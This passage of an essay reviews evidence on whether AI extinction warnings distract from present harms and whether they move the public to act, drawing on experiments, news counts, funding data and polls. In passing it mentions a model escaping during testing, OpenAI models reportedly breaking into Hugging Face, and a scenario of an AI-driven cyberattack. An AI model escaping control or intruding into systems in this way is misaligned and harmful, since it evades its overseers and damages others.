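Blake Richards and three colleagues suggested that summer, in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing. This doesn't explain which subjects lose attention. Talk of extinction could take it from algorithmic bias, but it could equally take it from subjects unrelated to AI. Richards and his colleagues were themselves worried about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) likewise compares extinction by AI with a pandemic still under way and a nuclear threat made imminent by the war in Ukraine. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, argued more specifically in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical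 harms above existing ones redirects resources and legislative attention.

The argument returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) observed that the views about AI risk that reached the masses were some of the most extreme. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) complained that a constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse. Ball (2026) made the argument more bluntly in the title *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

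In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that warning of extinction is a convenient way for tech executives to avoid dealing with known harms, whether or not they believe the warnings. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Lennard also objects to presenting the future of AI as either destruction or salvation, because this leaves out the data centers and AI weapons that already exist.

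The timing can also support the opposite conclusion. By September 2026, newspapers had been carrying extinction warnings for more than three years, and a broad movement against data centers had formed in that time. The movement might have grown faster without the warnings, but its growth is hard to reconcile with the view that talk of extinction crowds out everything else.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, made a milder case in a November 2026 interview, which Mills (2026) published as *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. Mollick thinks people should obviously worry about the apocalypse. But he fears that if all the panic about AI is about that, nobody will be able to discuss anything else, such as how to encourage employers to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. In his view, people also lose the chance to plan for benefits,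 such as AI tutors for every student.

### What happens when people read about extinction

Only the claim about individual concern has had a direct experimental test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024, with 3,000 people in February, 3,000 in May and 4,800 in June. Half of the May participants lived in Britain, and all the others lived in the United States. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterward.

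Participants in three groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

In the first study, participants rated how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. The researchers then realized that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how much it would matter. In the second study, participants therefore gave separate ratings for the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and its impact if it occurred. The third study used all three measures.

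The table shows how the existential headlines affected ratings. A change of +0.28 means that people who read them gave ratings 0.28 points higher, on average, than the control group. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P value is stricter because it accounts for the chance results that turn up when researchers run many tests. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

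| Type of risk | Measure and scale | Study | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | Capability, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Existential | Capability, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Existential | Capability, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate | Capability, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate | Capability, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
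| Immediate | Capability, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate | Impact, 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Immediate | Impact, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

In six of the seven estimates, people rated immediate risks higher after reading about extinction, although only one of those increases remains statistically significant after the adjustment. If the reading had distracted people, their ratings should have fallen. The headlines may have made people slightly warier of AI in general, or they may have had no effect on views of immediate harms.

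The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which is the largest change in the table and misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance by a thousandth. People who had read about the end of humanity seemed to think that a harm such as bias or misinformation would matter less if it happened, perhaps because they were comparing it with extinction. Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. Its figures imply a true change between a drop of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a drop as large as the one in Study 2, at least for the people in Study 3. But the fall in Study 2 is better described as unconfirmed than as refuted, because the studies differed in whom they asked and how. In Study 3, all the participants were American and rated every statement. In Study 2, half were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement per category.

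In every group of Study 3, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd, since extinction would be worse than any amount of misinformation. Some may have given existential harms a lower impact rating because they doubted the scenario, instead of imagining that it had come true.

Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. The experiments leave open several ways that such discussion could distract. Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of weekly coverage. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of extinction stories, so any lasting effect of those stories would be present in every group and would not show up as a difference between them. Participants could also give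 high scores to both extinction and bias without choosing between them, while an editor has only one front page and a legislature has a limited number of sitting days. An experiment on the public cannot settle how editors, legislators and funders behave.

Public opinion may also have changed since 2024. The participants answered before the events of September 2026 brought talk of extinction to a mass audience, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from that month, still relies on Hoes and Gilardi for the point about individuals. It calls the wider question contested and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

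### Space in the news and in politics

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, provide the most useful news counts. They collected English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to extract and classify the harms they described. They found 16,312 articles that mentioned at least one harm. An article can fall into several categories, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100 percent.

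| Category | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to self-worth | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

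On these figures, extinction did not dominate the news when *Nature* and others were complaining about it. Economic harms appeared in about a quarter of the articles, and discrimination in 13 percent. The critics' best evidence is that extinction got nearly four times as many articles as energy, water and pollution combined. But journalists may have neglected data centers for reasons unrelated to extinction. Right-leaning outlets covered extinction more than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 percent of articles) and the environment less (0.7 against 2.4 percent). Extinction coverage could have displaced environmental coverage, though the outlets' politics are a simpler explanation. In the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets gave misinformation nearly equal shares of their coverage, 21.6 and 20.8 percent, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025).

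The counts have weaknesses. When Allaham and colleagues checked the language model against 1,060 harms they had classified by hand, it had put about 15 percent of them in a plainly wrong category. They could also retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. The main problem for testing distraction is that the figures pool almost three years. A proper test would have to check whether stories about discrimination became rarer when stories about extinction became common in the spring of 2023. It would also have to separate both trends from the effect of ChatGPT's release, which increased interest in everything to do with AI. The proportions may be different after September 2026, when Fox News published *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026), but one headline is not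 enough to show that they changed.

Swoboda and colleagues point to Google search trends showing that interest in AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew as concern about existential risk rose. Copyright may have been an exception, since searches for it during 2022 and 2023 tended to fall when searches for existential risk rose, after allowing for general interest in AI. Such correlations are weak evidence in either direction because the same news event can raise or lower several kinds of search at once.

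Present harms have also kept a place in politics. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 at the height of the first wave of extinction warnings, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues cite both examples as evidence against the distraction hypothesis. One of these researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and a few favorable cases are not a systematic count. Still, the veto is hard to explain if fear of catastrophe was displacing all other concerns in California politics.

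*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments. Job displacement and lost income made up 53.1 percent of what members said about threats, followed by employers' control over workers at 19.5 percent. These legislators did discuss present and approaching harms. Because the study covered only debates about work, it cannot show how much parliamentary time went to extinction.

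International summits fit the hypothesis better. At the first, which the British government held in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness together. Swoboda and colleagues reply that summits naturally take up global problems, much as climate summits discuss warming before local air pollution. By the Paris summit of February 2025, policymakers had moved away from existential risk, a shift that a commentary from the think tank Brookings welcomed. The Paris program gave more time to work and the environment, but it also gave a great deal to investment and innovation, so not all of the time previously spent on extinction went to present harms.

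Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, wrote in 2025 that he had been wrong about distraction. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for laws. He thought events since the executive order had confirmed neither worry, because safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work while refusing to cooperate. President Trump's revocation of the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 supports this reading, because it removed the provisions on bias as well as those on dangerous capabilities.

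### Money and staff

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that existential risk receives outsized resources. They wrote the paper for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated decisions. According to Loi and colleagues, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They add that its money also reached Congress through a fellowship that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. The following year, Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's forums on AI. The forums give their argument less support, because only one of the nine was mainly about alignment and doomsday scenarios, while others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

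The $336 million shows that research on existential risk can attract a lot of money. It is evidence of distraction only if there is reason to think the donors would otherwise have paid for work on present harms. A donor who fears extinction might have funded pandemic prevention instead. The Future of Life Institute (2018) made roughly this argument, saying that the two kinds of work drew on "two growing pies" and attracted different kinds of people, and that few researchers had moved from one to the other. The institute had an interest in saying so, and existential risk research was then so small that it could hardly have taken much from other fields.

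Critics of the extinction framing continued to receive grants in 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its support for Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced plans to give more than $200 million to work on AI's present effects. Extinction warnings did not leave such groups without funds, though the grants might have been larger without them.

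The distraction argument is more plausible for public money than for private donations. Private donors can each follow their own convictions, but a government institute has one budget and one staff, so studying how to control future systems can directly reduce what is left for auditing the ones in use. Loi and colleagues mention the British government's Alignment Project, which has an international coalition of funders. Budget records could show whether it took money from other work on AI, from unrelated programs or from no particular program.

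### Is it a false choice?

Part of the dispute would disappear if present harms could themselves cause an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms build up until a further shock causes a collapse from which people cannot recover. Under the more familiar decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence.

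Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Personalized propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible. Governments of every kind watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these alone would end civilization. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents, markets crash, and governments that nobody trusts any longer cannot organize a response. Riots and regional wars follow. A world with working institutions might have recovered from the same attack.

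An obvious objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That example supports the claim that a collapse could spread quickly, but not that it would be permanent, because the world recovered. The accumulative hypothesis needs a reason why people could never rebuild, and the story mostly assumes there is one. Still, someone who doubts that the collapse would be permanent could accept the rest of the argument and consider the collapse a catastrophe worth preventing.

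If the hypothesis is right, work against surveillance or manipulation also helps reduce existential risk, so the choice between them is partly false. Loi and colleagues suggest a similar chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, and weaker democracy leaves governments unable to cooperate and so unable to deal with any existential threat. Campaigners on present harms might hesitate to adopt this argument. Under it, a person wrongly denied welfare by a computer matters as an early symptom of collapse, when the wrong done to that person is reason enough to act.

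Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, are among those who say people should discuss both kinds of harm. Loi and colleagues think this fails in practice because of how longtermists calculate harm. Suppose the future could contain a quadrillion people. Reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million would then save a billion lives on average, and no present harm could outweigh that. They argue that dialogue is impossible when one side's method is designed to override the other's concerns.

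The objection is sound against anyone who reasons strictly this way. It is much weaker against people who fear extinction because it would kill everyone now alive. For them, the same one-in-a-million reduction is worth about 8,000 lives, a large benefit but comparable to other things governments spend money on. A person can also believe that future generations matter enormously and still hold that nobody may violate a living person's rights to benefit those generations.

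Businesses and governments routinely deal with probable small losses and improbable huge ones at the same time. They estimate the likelihood and impact of each, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, insure against it or stop the activity that causes it. They could treat discrimination by software and extinction the same way, with a response in proportion to each. But experts' estimates of the probability of extinction run from practically zero to near certainty, so people would still disagree about how to respond. The comparison would at least make clear that the two sides differ mostly over how much weight to give a danger that nobody has yet observed. The usual labels, "short-term" and "long-term", hide this, especially now that some researchers expect the worst within a decade.

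### Where the trade-offs are real

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction hypothesis is largely unsupported, but they concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing racist and abusive material from training data can reduce discrimination, yet on some accounts of existential risk it would do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control. A laboratory with a fixed safety budget has to decide how much to spend on removing it.

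Lawmakers also have to decide which AI systems a law covers. A rule that applies only to the largest models, as people who warn of extinction tend to recommend, will miss a small program that sorts job applicants. Newsom gave a similar reason for the 2024 veto, saying that smaller, specialized models could be just as disruptive. A rule that covers particular uses, such as hiring or policing, will miss a powerful model that escapes during testing, before anyone has put it to use. Kasirzadeh recommends both kinds of oversight: a central authority to watch the most advanced development, and a network of bodies to track accumulating damage in each sector. A legislature could create both, and measures such as incident reporting would help with either.

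The conflict comes later, when regulators have to enforce the rules. Testing whether a new model can design a pathogen takes different skills from investigating whether a landlord's software rejects Black tenants, and few people have both. A regulator with money for ten new staff must decide how many of each kind of specialist to hire.

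## Does the extinction framing move the public to act?

People who warn that AI could end humanity usually want the public to do something about it, such as sign a petition, write to a legislator or change how they vote. Researchers who study these warnings have measured whether people believe in the danger, worry about it, support a policy against it, and act. Evidence about one of these outcomes doesn't establish the others, though writers on AI often treat it as if it did. A person can think there is a 10 percent chance of extinction but rarely worry about it, or can disbelieve in the extinction risk but want strict rules for AI companies because of what chatbots do to children. Most people who support a law never do anything to help pass it.

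Reading or hearing about extinction makes people rate the danger higher, at least for a few minutes, and probably makes them more supportive of regulation. But when researchers test which messages about AI would make people act, extinction ranks last or close to it. Nearly all of this evidence predates the surge of public attention in September 2026, and campaigners produced much of it.

### Belief and worry

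In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of audience surveys taken before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people did not change their answer, and those who knew little about the subject were the most likely to raise theirs.

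| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it means little. The audience was also far from typical. When other researchers asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, the mean answer was 16.2 percent and the median 5 percent. The Harvard study had no comparison group, and some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard a speaker argue for a high one. Soares, who co-wrote the study, is also a campaigner and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name.

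*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports a more informative experiment, because it had a control group. Johanna Roniger, an Oxford master's student, had 1,200 Americans read one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, or no article. One article was frightening, one was hopeful and stressed efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. Participants then rated the existential risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The frightening article raised ratings the most and the hopeful one the least. Among those who read the frightening article, 9 percent chose the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share choosing the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which offset part of its effect.

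In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, the 97 people who read about catastrophic dangers came away with a less favorable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on the most relevant question, whether humans might lose control of AI. The evidence for the change in views about society was overwhelming, though it rests on a single question about whether AI's impact is positive or negative. The finding on safety testing is weaker, because participants answered different questions about it before and after reading, and the researchers did not compare the change with that of another group.

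A brief mention of extinction seems to do much less. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed some Americans a sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Fifty-five percent of them supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of those who didn't see it. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction raised ratings of existential risk only slightly.

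Other messages can lower the fear just as quickly. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends describing AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and is not conscious. In focus groups and interviews, people who had said that AI might one day take over seemed reassured when they read this. The institute advises advocates who want the public to focus on bias and injustice, and it treats fear of a takeover as a misconception. But the description does not rebut the argument for extinction, because Bostrom's case depends on a machine being capable and having the wrong goals, whether or not it is conscious. If one sentence about consciousness can calm people, many of them were probably picturing a film robot rather than thinking of Bostrom's argument.

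Kestin and Soares, Roniger, and Hou and colleagues all measured opinions soon after people had read or heard a warning. Their results show that a warning can shift opinion, but not that the shift lasts a week.

### Support for regulation

Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's. The hopeful article raised it slightly more than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Its readers were more likely to think that regulation would work, which may explain why they supported it despite being less frightened. The frightening article, however, had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and readers who felt hopeful were less supportive of the pause.

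These links between feelings and opinions are less certain than the effects of the articles, because the study randomly assigned the articles but not participants' feelings about them. The study also used only one article of each kind, so some other difference between the texts may have affected the results. Roniger asks for caution, saying she tested too many things without robust hypotheses.

Warnings that don't mention extinction can also have this effect. In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University ran a survey experiment with 3,165 Americans, published in *Science Communication* in 2025. One group read a mock news article on how AI could improve jobs, health care, public safety and education. Another read a parallel article on how AI could make them worse, and a control group read only a definition of AI. The article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by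 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the one on benefits raised them by 0.40. The article on risks also led people to rate federal regulation as more important, but only by 0.21 points, and the article on benefits did not lower that rating.

The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than thirty seconds on an article. This rule could not exclude anyone in the control group, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they read. Even so, it is plausible that the risk article changed expectations more than policy views, since a person can come to expect worse from AI and still doubt that the federal government will help.

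Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa found that negative messages about AI's environmental impact also increased support for regulation. It made little difference whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist. Neither this experiment nor the one at Georgia State compared warnings about present harms with warnings about extinction, so we can't tell from them which kind creates more support for a law.

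In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women to find a persuasive case for AI safety rules. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show their moment-to-moment reactions. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, a "kill switch" and tighter controls on chip exports. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that officials would enforce them competently.

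The groups also showed how much the reason given for a warning can matter. In July the script told participants to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that the July groups had dismissed as fearmongering seemed plausible to the August participants.

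The comparison was not controlled, because Engagious also made other changes to the script between the rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, and it acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Engagious does not say how many people took part. The result is best taken as a good hypothesis to test with a larger sample.

Support for regulation was already high, with or without these messages. *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 British adults, found that the public overwhelmingly favors more active regulation of AI. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, found substantial demand for government action on AI's economic effects. Campaigners therefore gain little by winning over a few more supporters, and the harder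 task is getting existing supporters to care enough to act.

### Willingness to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report the largest US comparison of extinction with other themes. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to test 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose which would make them most likely, and which least likely, to take action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas on a rating scale they could give them all high marks.

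Jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last overall. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked second to last in some groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A forced choice can rank messages but can't show whether any of them would make people act. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages, or none of them, would have made people act. The ranking also depends on how well the researchers wrote the three messages for each theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down its theme's average. The warnings about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, so people were not simply rejecting warnings of large-scale catastrophe.

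People do not necessarily act on the threat they rank first, either. Trippenbach and colleagues heard deep concern about jobs in focus groups, but participants rarely connected it with politics. Many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position.

All four researchers work for organizations with an interest in the subject. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which seeks to raise public concern about AI, and the other two are at the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They believe the danger of extinction is real, and they hope that mandatory testing, independent audits and other legal requirements prompted by more familiar harms will also help to prevent a catastrophe. That makes their finding more credible in one way, since they would presumably have welcomed evidence that warnings of extinction work.

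Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, published a preregistered randomized trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about various harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On the lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, lost jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The index compares harms with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people were willing to act.

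The trial measured action as well as intentions. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show whether reading about extinction led to fewer signatures than reading about water and electricity.

The lab's staff have campaigning backgrounds. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support projects, the lab's director mentions having been head of policy and advocacy at Oxfam and says the lab's founder worked extensively with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. The proposal also promises evidence that AI safety campaigners can use immediately. The winning theme was environmental, which fits that history. But random assignment and a plan registered in advance limit how far the researchers' sympathies could have affected the result.

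Extinction was a weak theme in both tests, but the strongest theme differed. Jobs did best among Americans and only moderately well in Britain. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test environmental messages. National circumstances may explain part of the difference, and so may the methods, since people in one test chose between short slogans and people in the other read about a single harm.

Events outside the laboratory are broadly consistent with both. PauseAI, which campaigns against the risk of extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest to date, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against one proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison favors the petition, because signing takes far less time than attending a protest. The town's residents could also hope to stop a particular building, while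 the London protesters could not expect to stop AI development immediately.

Campaigners can also influence policy by persuading legislators directly. ControlAI, with a team of three, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. Extinction may be a good subject for a private meeting with a legislator even if it is a poor one for a mass campaign, because a legislator has more time to hear the argument and more power to act on it. None of the message tests included legislators.

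Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a partisan subject reduces its potential to mobilize people. Their experiment recorded whether people signed petitions on Change.org. It dealt with AI's economic effects, so it is only indirect evidence about extinction. Still, it is one of the few studies to measure what people did instead of what they said they might do.

### Why might extinction fail to mobilize people?

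Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction is a weak theme. They acknowledge that they inferred all three from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI.

The first explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, often by dismissing the reminder. People might therefore notice a slogan such as "everyone dies" and then reject it. But the paper's main example of a story that engaged the public is also about death. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, after news coverage of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself following conversations with a chatbot. The explanation therefore holds only if people avoid thinking about their own deaths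 in particular.

Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion. They explain this by noting that people knew about Hiroshima and that millions still remembered bombed cities. If so, familiarity with a threat affects public opinion more than the prospect of death does. Roniger's results also fit the theory poorly, because people who read the frightening article became more inclined to look for information about AI risk and to talk about it, though the effect was small and she measured only their intentions.

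The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months will be eight times as large after a year and 512 times as large after three, but most people guess far too low. Psychologists have known about this bias since the 1970s and have found it even in highly educated people. It could make a sudden leap in AI's abilities seem absurd. That would explain why people disbelieve the warning, but not why those who do believe it don't act. The bias is also less relevant to slower scenarios such as gradual disempowerment, which don't depend on a sudden leap.

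The third is that people engage more readily with things that relate to themselves. The original research was about memory, and showed that people remember information better when they connect it with their own lives. A parent can imagine losing a child more easily than a takeover by machines, which nobody has lived through. The idea is plausible, but the evidence from Social Change Lab fits it only partly. Harm happening now moved people from concern to action, but so did concern for others.

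*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* tests a related idea, that vivid warnings work better. In the study, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but those about identifiable individuals did so more than those about statistics. Participants also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that this explained the difference. The study measured concern, so it remains unknown whether vivid stories lead to more action. A writer could presumably make extinction vivid too, by describing one family's experience of it.

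The most direct evidence is for anger, which was the only emotion that predicted action in the Social Change Lab trial. The lab had expected something like this. In a Waging Nonviolence (2025) article, it listed grievances first among five ingredients of a successful movement and called anger the most obvious one. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to be angry or calm, so people who were already inclined to protest may have been quicker to get angry.

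However, petitions that express outrage often go viral without attracting more signatures, according to PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*. One of the researchers, Leach, suggests that condemning an injustice may be satisfying enough to make further action seem less necessary. The study was observational, so something else about those petitions may explain the result. The result is also compatible with the earlier finding, because a petition's angry wording is not the same as the anger a reader feels.

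If anger does matter, the extinction framing is at a disadvantage that better writing might not overcome, because people usually get angry with someone for having done something, and extinction has not happened. An account of a company that broke its own safety rules gives them someone to blame. This might partly explain why the Hugging Face incident made such an impression in the Engagious groups, although the firm reports horror, not anger.

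### Have attitudes changed since September 2026?

Accounts of public opinion before that month differ on the trend. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI was holding steady at around 60 percent in various polls. They cite a 2023 British government survey and the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey. Others repeat the claim that this concern fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, and they also credit the Seismic Foundation.

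The second claim is hard to accept as it stands. The foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. One survey cannot show a fall over two years, so the earlier figure must come from another survey, perhaps with different wording or in different countries. Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the foundation, argue that extinction warnings have failed to move the public, but they reported no collapse in concern, even though one would have helped their case. Their account is the more reliable of the two, but they too compare different polls. Concern was widespread, and neither figure establishes a trend.

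In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). For context, two surveys that Kestin and Soares cite asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement.

| Date | People surveyed | Subject | Result |
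|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% agreed |
| 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | The same statement | About 40% agreed |
| June 2025 | About 10,000 people in five countries | Losing control of AI | Around 60% concerned |
| September 2026 | Americans | Future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

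These questions differ too much to give a reliable trend. But the 2023 result shows that well before September 2026, large majorities of Americans were willing to endorse a warning about extinction. No mass movement followed. The newer figure could reflect a real increase, or people may have moved from slight to serious concern without much change in the total share who are concerned. Pollsters would have to repeat the same question to find out.

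People can also be somewhat concerned about extinction while considering it unlikely, as many are about a house fire. In March 2026, *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) described an online study in which most people tended to be optimistic about AI and to disagree with extreme negative views of it. That finding can be compatible with 73 percent being concerned six months later.

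Most American adults (64 percent), including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026). The question was not about extinction, and respondents may have been thinking about jobs or data centers.

The events of 2026 have weakened one reason to expect extinction warnings to fail, which was Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that the danger was too abstract and too unlike anything people knew. The break-ins at real companies and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic have since provided incidents and possible culprits, which the short slogans of 2025 mostly lacked. Extinction might rank higher if researchers reran the message tests today.

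The polls alone do not show that the extinction framing moves the public to act. The earlier tests found that other subjects were more likely to make people act, not that people were unconcerned about extinction, and concern about those other subjects may have grown as well. The Quinnipiac question measures worry, and 70 percent agreement in 2023 was followed by a march of 300 people in 2026. A new trial that counted signatures separately for each message would be better evidence, as would membership figures for campaign groups before and after September.

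## Do AI companies gain by calling their technology dangerous?

Companies rarely tell the public that their product might kill everyone. When the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement to that effect in 2023, critics looked for a commercial reason. Their argument has four steps:

1. A machine that could end humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, so a warning about it is also a boast.
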